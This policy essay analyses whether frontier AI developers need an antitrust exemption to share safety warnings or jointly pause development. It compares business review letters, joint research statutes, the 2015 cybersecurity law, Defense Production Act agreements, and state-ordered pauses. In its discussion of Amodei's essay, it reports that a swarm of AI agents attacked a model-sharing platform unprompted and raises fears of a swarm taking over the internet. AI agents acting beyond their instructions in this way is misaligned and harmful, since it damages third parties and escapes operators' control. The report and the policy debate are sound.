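### Keeping the market open to newcomers

A pause among the leading developers does not shut anyone out by itself, but it would tempt them to try. If four companies stop and a fifth carries on, the fifth catches up. Some of the leading developers also sell cloud computing, and they could refuse capacity to any company that had not signed the agreement. The group could withhold from outsiders its warnings about attacks, or persuade large customers to buy only models that had passed a test a startup could not afford. Each measure would have a plausible safety rationale, and an exemption covering whatever a safety agreement requires might protect them all.

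Public regulation can also shut out newcomers. By "barriers to entry", Ferguson partly meant the rules the companies were requesting. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accused Anthropic of seeking a "protective moat of federal regulations and trade restrictions". Supporters of binding rules therefore have to explain how their rules would spare small developers.

The administration's secret framework for pre-release review shows how hard that is. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy, and a startup that cannot tell whether the framework covers its next model will struggle to plan a launch. Leaving out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may help companies catch up, but it also seems to spare some of the models that worry Washington most. A rule that exempts newcomers protects competition but sacrifices some safety. The leading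 developers should not decide how much of each to give up, since they gain whenever the rule falls harder on newcomers.

### Who should write the rules

A private agreement to slow AI would affect customers, smaller developers and people who might suffer if a model caused a disaster, none of whom would have a vote on its terms. But lawmakers have to weigh these interests in public and can be voted out. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, doubted that voluntary commitments would amount to more than "empty declarations".

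The companies have plenty of influence over lawmakers too. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had met with members of Congress dozens of times in recent weeks about federal AI safety policy. Legislation still gives rivals and consumer groups a chance to oppose a law before it takes effect, and it produces a published text that courts can interpret.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find that important parts of the AI industry are highly concentrated and stable enough to regulate, and argue that competition rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust suits brought afterwards. If they are right, refusing an exemption is not enough, because full enforcement protects existing competition but may do little to open a market that a few companies dominate for technical reasons.

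Enforcement also depends on the administration in power. Khan advised taking reports of the FTC's new investigation into AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson had said plainly that the president decides what the agency does. An administration could tell its enforcers to ignore an agreement if it wanted a slowdown, or to pursue a developer it disliked. States and private plaintiffs could still sue over the agreement, but they could not protect the developer.

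### Slowing down alone

Opponents of an exemption emphasize that competition law leaves a careful developer free to delay its own model. Even the consumers suing over the alleged slowdown pact accept that each company may slow its own work for safety. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the point more bluntly: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

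The main reply is Anthropic's argument for a joint pause, which is that a developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. If developer A spends six months testing a model while developer B releases a similar one untested, A's delay does not postpone the public's exposure to the dangerous capability. Felstead fears a race to the bottom on safety for this reason, and Lawfare argues that competition already rewards developers for cutting corners. Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

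This reply is strong because a company may legally slow down alone, but will probably not do so if it expects to lose its position.

Supporters of binding rules have a good argument for preferring a statute to a private agreement. If a statute required developers A and B to test their models before release, B could not gain by skipping the tests, and A would not need B's promise. A private agreement would cover only the companies that signed it, while a statute would also cover the least careful developer, which has the least reason to sign.

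Liability could have a similar effect without fixing a timetable. Hawley compares AI agents to any other product and says that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the company should be responsible. B would then have to pay for harm caused by its haste. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. If a catastrophe caused more damage than a developer's total assets could cover, the developer would not pay for the rest, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little.

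Opponents of an exemption who also reject public rules cannot give this answer. They have to believe either that the danger is small or that each company's own caution will be enough. Trump has taken the first view and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Anyone who opposes an exemption but takes the danger seriously needs Congress to act, and Johnson signalled in September that the House would take up no AI bill before the November election. A US statute would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, which troubled several Republicans at Hawley's hearing, but an exemption could not make those developers join a private pact either.

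### Safety talks without an exemption

In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) argue that AI companies can coordinate on safety without an exemption if they do so through a standards body that is broadly representative, works under government supervision and preserves competition. They call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose this structure for safety talks before Congress acts, "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Both work at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly.

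Each feature answers one of the objections to a private pact. Giving smaller developers and customers seats makes it harder for the leaders to write a standard that only they can meet, and industries have abused safety standards in that way before. Under government supervision, someone with no stake in slower competition sees the terms. A standard can also let each developer decide when to release a model. For instance, the body might specify the safeguards that a model needs if it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Each developer would then test its own model and launch when it was ready, without promising its rivals to wait.

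The response of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to Amodei partly supports the case against an exemption. According to Huamani, Altman welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

The proposal works better for common tests and safeguards than for a pause. A body that told every developer to stop training for six months, whatever its tests had found, would be limiting output, even if it called the limit a standard. A state or a subscriber could still sue over the limit despite the supervision. A voluntary standard also would not solve the problem of the careless rival, which could stay out of the body or ignore its standards. If the members promised one another to comply, that would again be an agreement among competitors. The government would need a statute to make compliance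 compulsory.

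## The case that existing law and official guidance are enough

Some antitrust lawyers oppose an exemption because they think developers seldom need one. In their view, most joint safety work is already lawful, but a cautious company cannot be sure of this in advance. They want the authorities to explain how they will apply the law, and developers to use procedures that have existed for decades.

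### Who takes this view

Sam Altman comes close to this view, since he saw no need to wait for an exemption. The main change he described in his 14 September reply to Amodei, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026), was one OpenAI could make alone. The company now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman also favoured shared industry standards for safety and monitoring. These require cooperation but need not limit anyone's output, and neither step amounts to a joint pause.

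Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues more generally in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room to work together on safety than the dispute over a waiver suggests. He points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) quotes seven anonymous answers. Six reject an exemption, and four of those six would welcome guidance. The seventh would accept either. The Chamber chose the experts, and seven opinions are weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think. The six agree on little else. One wants regulation in advance because developers have shown that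 they lack the right incentives, while another thinks a standards body could handle the problem under present law.

### Joint research ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers the firmest protection now available. Congress passed it in 1984 and widened it in 1993 and 2004. It covers joint ventures to do research, run experiments, test prototypes and exchange research information. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has used the Act since 2020.

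A court must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff cannot win by calling it illegal per se. The members get this protection automatically. To limit the damages they might owe, they have to take some further steps:

1. The developers sign a written agreement to form the venture.
2. Within 90 days, they tell the Justice Department and the FTC who is taking part and what the venture is for.
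3. One of the agencies publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, normally within 30 days.
4. From then on, a plaintiff who sues over conduct that the notification describes, and wins, recovers only the actual loss, with interest and costs.

Subscribers who proved a loss of $200 million would ordinarily collect $600 million, but after a notification they would collect only the $200 million. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim may also have to pay the developers' legal fees.

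Both protections also apply to claims under state antitrust law, so neither a state attorney general nor a private plaintiff can avoid them. This makes the Act more useful than any promise from a federal agency.

But the Act is narrow. Felstead points out that it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes exchanges of price, cost and marketing information that the venture does not need, and most promises by members to limit their other research. An agreement to pause training is a promise to limit research, so it would fall outside the Act even if no finished product were involved. Felstead would like Congress to change this.

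The 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards bodies that are open, balance the interests of those involved and allow appeals, but not to the companies that take part in them. If Hanley and Rao's proposed standards body for AI safety qualified, it would face only single damages, while OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they agreed there.

### Business review letters

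Before developers begin a plan, they can write to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to ask whether it would sue over it. They must describe the plan in full and hand over the relevant documents. The division may ask for more and may consult customers and competitors. It then says that it has no present intention to sue, that it might sue, or that it will not give an opinion. It publishes the request and its answer, though companies can ask it to keep trade secrets confidential.

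The department can still sue if the plan turns out to harm competition. But in practice the letter almost removes the risk of a federal criminal case, because the department says it has never prosecuted a company that had made full disclosure.

An ordinary review often takes several months, which is too slow for a developer that has just found a dangerous capability. The department moved faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 24 March 2020 it promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days of receiving all the information it needed. On 4 April it cleared a plan by McKesson, Cardinal Health and three other distributors to work with federal agencies to get masks, gowns and other protective equipment to hospitals. In July it cleared six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, to share information about factories and raw materials so that they could expand production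 of antibody treatments. The companies promised not to exchange information about prices.

Developers could copy much of this. In asking to run joint tests on unreleased models, they might promise, as the drug companies did, to keep commercial information out of the exchange, and might propose giving CAISI the supervisory role that federal agencies had in the distributors' plan. A request to pause would be harder to model on these letters, since the distributors and drug companies were trying to supply more. One letter, from May 2020, did concern a shrinking supply. It let pork producers share advice on killing hogs humanely after meatpacking plants closed, but the supply of pork had fallen because of the closures, not because the producers had agreed to reduce it.

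### From one letter to a general rule

A letter answers only the companies that asked, but the authorities can base a general policy on it. In 2000 the Justice Department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for power companies to exchange information about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the department and the FTC extended the same reasoning to every industry. They said that hacking methods, attack signatures and defences differ from commercial information, and that sharing them "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns". Congress added a statutory exemption the following year.

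ICLE's *Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* ask the agencies to reaffirm the 2014 statement, whatever the market shares of the companies involved. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, is a research group generally wary of antitrust intervention. It cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's effort to stop others from copying their models. The companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum but were reportedly unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other.

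An AI version of the 2014 statement could easily cover jailbreaks. It would be more useful if it also settled how much one developer may tell another about an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities, because lawyers have much less to rely on for that question.

### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

For 24 years, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. These included safety zones, within which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful without studying it closely. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), sets out two of these zones and one from the agencies' 1996 statements on health care, which companies in other industries also followed. The table adds the closest European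 rule.

| Collaboration | Condition for the safe harbour | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any (US, 2000) | The participants and the venture hold no more than 20% of each affected market | Withdrawn in December 2024 |
| Research and development (US, 2000) | At least three other independent research efforts could do closely similar work | Withdrawn in December 2024 |
| Exchange of statistics (US, 1996) | A third party collects data more than three months old from at least five companies, none supplying over 25% of any figure, and hides whose data is whose | Withdrawn in 2023 |
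| Research and development between competitors (EU, 2023) | The parties together hold no more than 25% of the relevant markets | In force |

The 20% zone would not have helped the leading AI developers, which together hold far more than a fifth of any plausible market for frontier models. The 2000 guidelines also excluded agreements that are illegal per se from that zone, however small the companies. The research zone might have helped. Ryan Baasch, the White House official, counted at least five frontier developers in March. If two of them formed a research venture, three would remain, just enough for the zone to apply. If three joined, it would no longer apply unless the agencies also counted Chinese developers. A pause works better the more developers it includes, but including more of them would have removed this protection.

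The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They said the guidelines had fallen behind the case law, contained safe harbours with no basis in the statutes, used outdated methods of analysis, and did not address newer developments such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. As the FTC's chair, he has been suspicious of an exemption for AI developers but has also said that businesses need transparency and predictability from enforcers. These positions are compatible and close to what most of the Chamber's panel wants.

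On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The replies from three research organisations overlap a good deal:

- ITIF wants all three US safety zones back, with wider room for sharing data that is old, anonymous or not commercially sensitive.
- ICLE wants the 20% zone back and a 25% zone for research, with a two-year grace period for ventures whose market share later grows past the limit. It would also protect pools of AI training data if an independent party runs them, strips out commercial plans and opens them to everyone on equal terms.
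- Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*, asks for safe harbours for AI research, data centres, safety standards and some kinds of information sharing. Alden Abbott was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021 and now works at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre.

Abbott's proposal comes closest to what safety researchers need. He would let companies agree on testing methods, categories for reporting incidents, and ways of stopping models from producing dangerous content, but he would not extend any safe harbour to "naked agreements" on output. Even the people asking for more lenient guidelines have not asked the agencies to approve a pause.

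The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November the Chamber's panellists were still asking for guidance. One panellist preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The events of December 2024 show the disadvantage of that flexibility. If a developer plans a three-year testing programme around a safety zone, a new administration may remove the zone by the second year.

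### Guidance in the EU and the UK

European companies have more legal certainty for joint research. The EU's research block exemption automatically applies the exception in Article 101(3) to agreements that meet its terms. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign, and they get two years to adjust if it later rises above that. The exemption is a regulation rather than a policy statement, so it binds national courts as well as the Commission. The UK has a similar order with the same market-share limit.

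ICLE gives the example of a research venture whose members hold 22% of a market. The venture may be lawful in both Europe and the United States, but a European company can establish this quickly, while an American one must pay lawyers for a full analysis. The European advantage would be smaller for the leading AI developers, whose combined share may well exceed 25%. A pause would not qualify for the block exemption, which excludes agreements whose object is to limit output or to stop the parties from doing unrelated research.

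The European Commission can issue an informal guidance letter when a plan outside the block exemption raises a new legal question. In April 2020 it sent one to Medicines for Europe, a trade association, about cooperation to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. These letters do not bind national courts or national competition authorities. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that "Europe has nobody to ask", which is right about a waiver but too pessimistic about advice. The Commission may also formally declare, on its own initiative, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. National courts could not contradict such a decision, but the Commission made none in the first two decades it held the power.

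A favourable letter from the European Commission may also offer little protection under US law. The Commission supported a plan by carmakers to negotiate patent licences as a group. According to ICLE, a senior US Justice Department official called that support "unfortunate" and warned that US law would probably treat such groups as illegal per se. Developers that sell the same model everywhere would need consistent answers from several authorities.

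The UK's CMA has gone furthest in inviting companies to talk to it. Under an open-door policy it has run since October 2023, companies can bring it a draft environmental agreement, and it tells them informally whether it sees a problem and how they might fix it. If they have disclosed everything relevant and dealt with any concerns, the CMA will not fine them for going ahead. The Fairtrade Foundation was an early user, with a plan for retailers to buy more Fairtrade products. For climate change agreements, the CMA will also count benefits to all UK consumers, not only to those who buy the product.

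The CMA could offer AI developers the same service it offers companies making environmental agreements, without waiting for Parliament. Much of the benefit of both environmental and safety agreements goes to people who never bought anything from the companies. The policy currently covers only environmental goals, and even there it does not stop a customer from suing for damages.

### Private lawsuits and pauses

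The suit that four consumers filed in September shows that reassurance from officials may carry little weight in court. It seeks triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. According to Stan, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The consumers cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk. They argue that the companies went ahead anyway, citing Altman's remark about not waiting and a later confirmation that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

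A business review letter would have strengthened the defendants' account by showing that they had disclosed their plans first, but it would not have been a defence. Although a judge may find the department's reasoning persuasive, a civil plaintiff who proves a per se violation need not show that the defendants meant any harm. The procedure also covers only proposed conduct, so if OpenAI and its rivals have already begun something, they can ask about the next stage but not about what they have done so far.

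This weakness matters less for joint tests and warnings about attacks. That conduct is probably lawful, so a clear statement from the agencies would mostly reassure companies about lawsuits they would win. The weakness matters more for a pause, because if the agencies wrongly told developers that a pause was lawful, the developers could rely on that advice and still lose lawsuits brought by their customers.

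In September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Developers could take that as an invitation to submit a plan. They would do best to propose the narrower kind of pause, in which each company holds back only its own model if that model fails a common test. The department would have more trouble with a plan that made the other developers stop too, because no existing letter or guideline is a clear precedent for approving a limit on output.

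## The case for a narrow exemption by statute

An act of Congress can stop a state or a subscriber from suing over a pause, which no letter or guideline can do. Supporters of a narrow exemption want Congress to protect certain safety activities from antitrust suits and leave the developers' other conduct under the ordinary law. Some proposals cover only warnings and discussions, while others also cover an agreement to stop.

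### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

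He did not propose to halt training. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
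3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, which raises no antitrust problem. The second step does, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Huamani reported that he wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part, but the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

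That wording has two problems. "Issue" suggests an agency could act quickly, but an agency's promise does not bind private plaintiffs, so the waiver would need a basis in statute. "Conversations" is narrower than the second step of the plan. If Congress protected talks between developers but not the deal they reached, they could safely discuss a limit on the pace of development but not adopt one. The protected talks might even help a plaintiff prove that they had adopted one, unless Congress also kept the talks out of evidence.

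According to Stan, the consumers suing the companies over the alleged slowdown pact respond to Amodei in their complaint that no such waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption, and that no agency compelled the conduct. The plaintiffs object to the companies acting without an exemption, not to their asking for one.

By November, Amodei was putting more weight on direct regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Congress set such a wait, developers would obey it without needing promises from their rivals. An exemption would then matter mainly before the law took effect, or for dangers that Congress had not foreseen.

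### The Banks and Schiff provision

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, had already tried to get an exemption through Congress. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that their effort had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The idea therefore had some support in both parties before Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz attacked it in September. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year.

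A narrow exemption could let AI developers warn each other about attacks, or it could let them agree to stop training for a fixed period. An exemption for warnings would add little to what competition law probably allows already. An exemption for pauses in training would be the first US statute to let AI developers limit their output together. Neither was law by 18 September, when the consumers filed their complaint.

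### Whether a state could do it instead

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government, not only Congress, can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law.

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Sherman Act to a California programme that restricted the sale of raisins to keep prices up. Under later cases, companies can rely on such a programme only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. A state law that merely allowed developers to agree among themselves would not meet the supervision requirement.

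California could therefore act without Congress by passing a law under which state officials review and approve each pause. That might be easier than getting a bill through Congress, and it could protect a limit on output, which the joint research statute does not protect. But the doctrine is a defence only to federal antitrust law, so a Texas court might still apply Texas antitrust law to a pause that affected customers in Texas. Congress could also override the state programme at any time, and only Congress can settle the question for the whole country.

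### The 2015 cybersecurity statute

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how a narrow exemption can work. Under the Act, two or more companies do not violate antitrust law if they exchange information about cyber threats, share defensive measures, or help each other prevent and investigate attacks, as long as they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption also covers state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal antitrust law. Companies can use the exemption without getting permission or notifying anyone first.

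The same statute lists conduct it does not permit, including price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A company can tell a rival how an attacker got in, but it cannot include its launch schedule in the warning.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the statute already covers part of what AI developers want to share, but because that coverage is uncertain, he recommends that Congress add an express AI clause or pass a similar law for the risks of frontier models. The statute protects exchanges about threats to computers and their data, and it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to culture a dangerous virus has broken the terms of service but arguably hasn't attacked a computer system, so a warning about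 that trick may fall outside the exemption.

The statute's expiry date has also caused trouble. Congress let the statute lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it in November as part of the deal that ended a government shutdown, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. A developer that wants to rely on it in December 2026 first has to check whether Congress has renewed it again.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

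The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, takes a different approach. Under section 708, competitors can make a "voluntary agreement" to help meet a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The companies cannot start the process themselves. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The president, or a senior official with delegated power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
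2. An official with delegated power gets the Attorney General's approval to consult the companies. The Attorney General first consults the FTC's chair.
3. The government announces a meeting at least seven days ahead. An official chairs it, representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and someone keeps a full transcript. Officials can close the meeting to the public if it concerns sensitive matters.
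4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary.
5. The Attorney General finds that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes the finding.
6. The companies carry out the agreement, keep records, and let officials inspect them. The government can change or end the agreement.

A company that follows these rules gets a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. It must prove that it stayed within the agreement, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 has no expiry date, unlike most of the Act.

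During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 to sponsor an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. FEMA began the work with a public meeting on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. It set general terms, under which FEMA and the companies wrote more detailed plans for particular goods. The first plan, for protective equipment, followed in December.

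FEMA's agreement is an encouraging precedent for AI developers because it let competitors coordinate supply in an emergency, under government supervision, and keep a defence against private suits, which a business review letter does not provide. But the agreement, like the business review letters from the pandemic, was meant to increase supply. It would be much harder for the Attorney General to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would do if the request were to produce fewer AI models, or to produce them later.

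### Felstead's amendment

Felstead would rather adapt the existing joint research statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act excludes limits on output, so he proposes that Congress include those that are "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation". The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Only specific events could trigger it, such as the discovery of a new vulnerability or dangerous capability in a model.

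This would not be a full exemption. A pause would get only the Act's existing protections, so a plaintiff could still sue over it and win. Felstead intends this because he does not want to free frontier developers from antitrust scrutiny. But Congress would also have to say that courts may count a reduction in serious risk as a benefit. Otherwise, developers would get a full trial but might be unable to make their main argument.

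### A 75-day pause under each model

Suppose developer A finds, before release, that its next model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Developers B, C and D are training similar models. A warns them, and the four discuss what to do. They agree that from 10 March to 24 May none of them will train or release a model of that kind, and they let outside evaluators check that everyone has stopped.

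| Step | Waiver for safety conversations | 2015 cybersecurity statute, if in force | Section 708 | Felstead's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warns its rivals | Covered | Covered for methods of attack | Not covered before officials open talks | Probably rule of reason |
| The four discuss a response | Covered | Covered for defences, not for launch plans | Covered in official meetings | Probably rule of reason |
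| They stop for 75 days | Not covered | Not covered | Covered once officials approve | Rule of reason; single damages after notice |
| Evaluators check them | Doubtful | Not covered if rivals learn training plans | Covered if the agreement provides for it | Same as for the pause |

The 2015 statute does not cover the four developers' promise to stop. It lets them exchange defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks hacking requests, but a promise to withhold a product is not an exchange of information. If A had discovered a biological danger instead, even its warning would probably fall outside the statute.

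The problem with section 708 is timing. FEMA took 88 days to get from its public meeting to an effective agreement. At that speed, a first meeting on 10 March would lead to approval on 6 June, almost two weeks after the pause was due to end. The developers would have a defence for their talks in official meetings from the start, but not for a pause that began before approval. They could solve this by getting an agreement approved in advance that specifies the trigger and the 75-day pause. But the president would still have to want the agreement, and an administration that calls the companies' request "moat-digging", as Law360 reported, is unlikely to sponsor one.

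Felstead's amendment would be the fastest, because the four developers could sign a contract and pause the same day. But the Act's deadline for notifying the agencies is 90 days, so the developers could finish a short pause before they had to report it. Congress would need to require notice within a day or two.

The amendment would also leave developers with some of the cost. Suppose 40 million subscribers proved that the pause had reduced the value of their service by $2 a month for two and a half months. Even without tripled damages, the developers would owe them $200 million. Developers might accept that risk if they believed they faced a catastrophe, but might not if they thought the danger unlikely.

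None of these US statutes would protect the four developers in Europe. If they sold the same models there, they would still have to comply with Article 101.

### Keeping the exemption narrow

Critics expect a narrow exemption to grow. According to Law360, the companies sought a "broad exemption", which already goes well beyond Amodei's "certain kinds of safety conversations". A loosely written trigger could also widen the exemption. Each new generation of models tends to be better at hacking than the last, so if "a dangerous capability" were enough to trigger it, developers could justify a pause before almost every launch.

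Congress could specify which capabilities and test results would allow a pause, and limit each pause to 75 days. A second pause would require a new finding. These limits would do little if the developers judged for themselves whether a model had met the criteria, so someone outside the companies would have to confirm it. CAISI has the technical staff to do so, but Congress would have to give it a legal role it lacks.

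Precise wording also becomes outdated. Congress wrote the 2015 statute for attacks on computer systems, years before chatbots raised concerns about pathogens, and an AI statute from 2027 might list the wrong dangers by 2030. A sunset date makes Congress review the text and ends an exemption that has turned out to protect a cartel. But protection can also lapse because of a budget dispute unrelated to the law's merits, as it did in 2025. The 2015 statute partly deals with this by continuing to protect actions that companies took before it expired. An AI statute could go further and let a pause already under way run to its agreed end.

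Hawley's charge that the companies would use an exemption to collude is harder to answer, but Congress could borrow some safeguards from the two existing statutes. It could copy the 2015 statute's ban on exchanging prices, costs, customer lists and competitive plans. It could also copy section 708's provisions for competition officials to attend meetings, for a transcript to be kept, and for the government to end the agreement. Advance notice would let the FTC and the Justice Department object before customers lost anything, although in an emergency the notice might have to arrive at the same time as the pause.

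These safeguards should stop a safety meeting from turning into a conventional price cartel. They would be less effective against an overly long pause, because developers can profit from delay without mentioning a price or a customer. An observer who heard them discuss only safety might be unable to tell whether the work required 75 days or 20. The observers would therefore need technical advisers who could ask what the developers planned to do each week and shorten the pause if the work was finished early.

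An exemption for warnings would need far fewer of these provisions. Companies do not reduce their output by exchanging jailbreaks and methods of attack, and the 2015 statute gives Congress most of the text it would need. A bill limited to warnings would not let companies agree to limit development. That would give Andrew Ferguson less reason for suspicion, but it also means the bill would not help four developers that had all decided to stop.

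## The case for giving the safety regulator the last word

Four developers that had all decided to stop would not need an exemption from competition law if a public body ordered each of them to stop, because they would be obeying a rule and would not have to promise one another anything. Supporters of this approach want a safety regulator that can require tests and order pauses, and they want its orders to prevail over competition law when the two conflict.

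A law could require developers to stop work when a model crossed specified capability thresholds. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though also the least likely in the near term, and Dario Amodei has moved towards the same view. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be policing itself. He also points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. If a public authority ordered them to stop, the companies would not choose when or for how long.

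### Why obeying an order is not a conspiracy

In 1980 voters in Berkeley, California, adopted rent control. Landlords sued, arguing that the ceiling on rents was price fixing that would have been illegal per se if they had arranged it themselves. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986) because the city had imposed the ceiling, and landlords who obey the same law have not, merely by doing so, conspired with one another.

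The same reasoning would protect AI developers. Suppose a regulator orders four developers not to train a certain kind of model for 75 days. Their output falls just as it would under a pause they had agreed privately, but they have made no agreement.

Official encouragement gives no such protection. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices up. They argued in court that federal officials had known about the scheme and wanted prices to rise. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, because Congress had created a formal procedure for approving such plans and the companies had not used it.

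Even a regulator's formal approval may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1959 the Federal Power Commission approved El Paso Natural Gas's takeover of another pipeline company while a Justice Department suit against the deal was still pending. The Supreme Court set the approval aside in 1962, and in 1964 it ordered El Paso to give up the company. Approval protects companies when a statute provides for it, and occasionally when a court finds implied immunity, as courts have in securities law. Without either, developers could still have to defend their agreement in an antitrust case, even if the safety regulator had approved the developers' own plan.

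### When a state gives the order

In *Parker v. Brown*, raisin growers had helped to draw up a programme that let them sell only 30% of their standard crop freely. The Supreme Court upheld the programme because California had adopted it as its own and enforced it with penalties. But the Court added that a state cannot protect companies simply by authorising them to break the Sherman Act or declaring their conduct lawful.

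*California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) set the two conditions that private companies must meet, a clear state policy and active supervision by officials. California failed the second condition. It made wine producers post resale prices and punished wholesalers that sold for less, but no official set the prices or checked whether they were reasonable. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers set rates together, and the rates took effect unless state officials objected. Some officials had checked only the arithmetic, and others had checked nothing. The court held that a power to supervise does not meet the condition unless officials use it.

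*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the supervision requirement to some public bodies. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent dozens of letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates needs supervision by someone outside that trade. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it.

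This case matters for AI because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. If a state filled its AI safety board with engineers on leave from three leading developers, the board's orders might get no more protection than a private agreement.

The table applies these cases to a pause. It assumes that the state has the power to regulate the developers concerned.

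| What the state does | Who settles the terms | Defence under federal antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a law that tells each developer to stop | The legislature | Strong |
| Authorises an independent agency to order pauses | The agency | Strong, if the law clearly intends to limit competition |
| Examines a pause drafted by developers and can rewrite it | Developers, then officials | Good, if the law clearly intends to limit competition |
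| Lets a drafted pause take effect unless an official objects | Developers | None if no official examined it |
| Creates a board controlled by AI companies | Competitors | None without outside supervision |
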